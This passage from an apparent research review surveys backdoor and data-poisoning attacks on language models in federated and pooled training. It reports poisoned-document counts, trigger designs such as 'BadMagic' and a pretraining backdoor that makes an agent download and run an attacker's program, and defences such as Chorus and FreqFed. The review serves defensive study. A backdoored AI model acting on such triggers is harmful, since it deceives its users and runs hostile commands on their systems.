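Some of these figures come from badly damaged models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and guessing uniformly among all its word fragments would give a score between about 32,000 and 152,000, depending on which of the three tested models was used. *FedGraph* reports a perplexity of about 256,000 under plain averaging, which is worse than uniform guessing. When attackers doubled their updates instead of enlarging them by 20%, the model produced little but "2024 2024". Full model replacement would require multiplying the update by ten here, so it may be impractical with adapters, although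 nobody seems to have tried it with one attacker in this setup.

The two studies had different results for defences. Zhao and colleagues found that Krum and FreqFed kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. In *FedGraph*, with four attackers among ten participants, FreqFed caught only 23% of the poisoned updates and FLAME 16%, and each excluded about half of the honest updates. Zhao and colleagues gave every participant data from the same distribution, so their results for Krum and FreqFed may not hold for organisations with different kinds of text.

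A server that starts screening updates late in training may find nothing. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of each averaged update pointed in the backdoor's direction. This share rose quickly, peaked, and then declined, because once the shared model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce almost no error and hardly affect local training. From then on, the affected participants' updates look much like everyone else's.

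### A lone attacker with different tasks

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that one participant can backdoor others' language models. Sixteen participants each exchanged adapters with three neighbours, without a server. The researchers divided two sets of instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, by type of task, such as summarising or answering questions, so that each participant had a strongly skewed mix of tasks (α = 0.1) but the same amount of data. One attacker added the word "BadMagic" to 15% or 30% of its instructions and replaced their answers with a refusal.

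After 24 rounds, the attacker's direct neighbours refused 48–63% of requests that contained the trigger, depending on the model and data. The worst-affected honest participant refused 78%. The attack had almost no effect for about the first ten rounds, and then its success rate climbed steeply, as the threshold in the green-car example would suggest.

This attacker did far better than the lone attackers among ten participants, probably because it supplies a quarter of its neighbours' averages in every round. Each honest participant averages four adapters, its own and three others. The attacker also discards the adapters it receives, which a hospital with tampered records would not do. The results varied between the three runs of each test, with a standard deviation of up to 29 percentage points.

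The same group's defence for image models reconstructs a trigger by adjusting pixels, which has no direct equivalent in text. In their new defence, Chorus, each participant tests a neighbour's adapter in two ways.

1. It shows the adapter an example in which an arbitrary word leads to a refusal, then sends a new request with that word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal more readily than clean ones. All the recipients of an adapter share their scores and reject it if most of them find too many refusals.
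2. It collects refusal sentences that the adapter tends to produce, and measures how much showing it such a sentence raises the probability that it repeats the sentence. An adapter that has already memorised the sentence hardly changes. If the example raises the log-probability by 2.0 in the recipient's own adapter but only 0.1 in the neighbour's, the ratio is 0.05, which is suspiciously low.

Chorus caught every poisoned adapter in the main experiments, wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones, and cut attack success among the attacker's neighbours to 2.2% or less. An adapted version of AlignIns, an older detector, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters. However, Chorus makes training take three to four times as long, and both of its tests check specifically for refusals, so a backdoor that makes a model recommend a certain drug, for example, would need different tests.

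### Unsafe instructions without an added trigger

An attacker can also use a topic as the trigger. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants trained on refusals about a chosen topic, and the shared model then refused requests on that topic. Each participant had 500 instructions, 3% of which were ordinary safety examples, and up to 20% of participants were malicious. At 20%, the model also tended to become less helpful and less safe overall, because the malicious data displaced ordinary instructions and safety examples. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep the share of malicious participants small.

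Several defences look for bad instructions where the data are stored. *FedDetox* (2026) is meant for participants who do not know that they hold toxic content, and cleans the text on their devices. *ProtegoFed* (2026) looks for poisoned examples by their effect on the gradient. Participants cooperate in this search because one participant's data may not be enough to recognise the poisoned examples. Like FL-PBM, the image filter described earlier, these methods cannot stop an attacker who controls the software. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) instead tries to identify malicious participants from their adapter updates alone. It does not need their cooperation, but it does need access to individual updates.

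### The number of poisoned documents or their share

Researchers used to describe attacks on pooled training by the share of the text that was poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

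The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each had normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and with 100 they did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share needed fell more than twentyfold while the number of documents needed stayed about the same.

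Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In another test, the attack required more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in the same batches, perhaps because the model has to train on them in a certain number of separate steps. A source's documents could therefore be less dangerous if the developer processes them all at once than if they are scattered at random.

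Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. They measured it immediately after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text, and did not test whether it would survive the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the model's language to German, slowly became less effective with further training on clean data.

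### Poison that survived later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested how later training affects backdoors planted during pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by issuing computer commands, first by imitating good examples, then by learning from preferences between answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

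The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request. The table shows success after all later training, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | File path, any of 32 samples | File path, single sample | Rare string, any of 32 samples | Rare string, single sample |
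|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The widely quoted 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. A user who makes the request once has about a 51% chance of receiving it. For the rare string, successes were concentrated in a few requests. Only 10.5% of requests succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, whereas about 44% would have if every request had the same 1.8% chance per attempt.

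For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of later training and 92.7% after the last. The clean data probably contained little that contradicted the backdoor. These results came from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2%.

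These experiments cannot separate the effects of the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training text, because every model trained on the same amount of text. They do suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for this kind of backdoor. With the rare string, the rate of success in at least one of 32 samples fell from 20.0% to 0.8% when Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%. If the documents had the same average length, 0.01% was about 50,000 documents, so even that many had almost no effect. Each figure comes from one run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger file-path trigger at lower shares.

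One contributor among 1,000 equally sized sources would supply 0.1% of the text. But the poisoned documents covered 20 technical fields and 50 styles, such as manuals and forum answers, and the researchers placed them at random among the clean ones. Text from one real hospital or website would be more uniform, which might make the backdoor generalise less well and the documents easier to filter out.

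### When clean data strengthen the backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did not dilute the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data made the poison stronger.

Their simplest example used 500 poisoned images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network labelled only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

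Without the added clean images, the network can fit the data by learning to label any 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a "7", because all the images of those digits carry the patch. With clean images of the same digits, the patch is the only reason left for the label. The backdoor worked almost every time on patched images of 0 to 4, with or without the clean images. The clean images therefore extended it to digits that the attacker had not poisoned.

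This weakens one argument that differences between sources hinder an attack, which is that a trigger may fail on classes missing from the attacker's data. If other sources hold clean examples of the classes the attacker does have, those examples may help the model apply the trigger to the missing classes.

The effect was larger in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had continued for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

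Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q · n_c))

L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger appears, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, q, runs from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same 100,000 clean ones, L is at most 0.06, whatever the value of q.

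The experiments broadly agree with the formula. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, and the model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the behaviour at all. Once the poisoned share was very low, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor. The formula does not cover every case, since one of the two language models learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

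Pooling text from several sources can create the necessary contrast by accident. Suppose one hospital's records all carry its letterhead, and someone has tampered with the treatment advice in them. Other hospitals' records describe the same diseases without the letterhead, so the combined model may learn to give the bad advice whenever the letterhead appears. Testing a model trained only on that hospital's records could miss the problem. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features specific to one source before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

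### How far the sources really differed

The assumption that other sources dilute an attack is reasonably well supported for federated averaging among ten participants, but much less so for pooled training. However, most of the experiments used sources that differed little from one another.

| Work | Who or what carried the poison | Differences between sources |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One to ten of ten participants | None by design |
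| *FedGraph* | One to four of ten participants | Length of texts |
| Biswas and colleagues | One of 16 participants | Type of task, α = 0.1 |
| Souly and colleagues | Documents scattered at random | No separate sources |
| Hu and colleagues | Documents scattered at random | No separate sources |
| Clarke and colleagues | One part of a constructed mixture | Trigger and, in some tests, type of data |

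*FedGraph* varied how much the participants' data differed, but only with four attackers. Its text reports the 61.82% attack success mentioned earlier at α = 0.1, but its detailed results list that figure at α = 0.5 and show 55.85% at α = 0.1, the lowest of the five levels tested. At α = 100, success was 72.92%. Contrary to the paper's conclusion, the attacks therefore tended to weaken as the participants' data became more different, at least when the data differed in text length.

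Only Biswas and colleagues combined a single attacker with strongly differing tasks, and they did so by dividing existing datasets. None of these studies used private text that separate organisations had collected.

None of them tested whether contrasting clean data can strengthen a backdoor when the data stay with their owners. The digit experiment of Clarke and colleagues could be adapted to test this with little compute. One of ten participants would hold the 500 patched images, and the clean images of 0 to 4 would be split among the other nine. If every participant took one ordinary gradient step on all its data per round, the average of their updates, weighted by the amount of data, would equal a step on the pooled data, so the clean images should strengthen the backdoor. With many local steps between averages, the poisoned participant would train for longer without the contrast, and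 averaging with the other nine might weaken the backdoor more than their clean images strengthen it.
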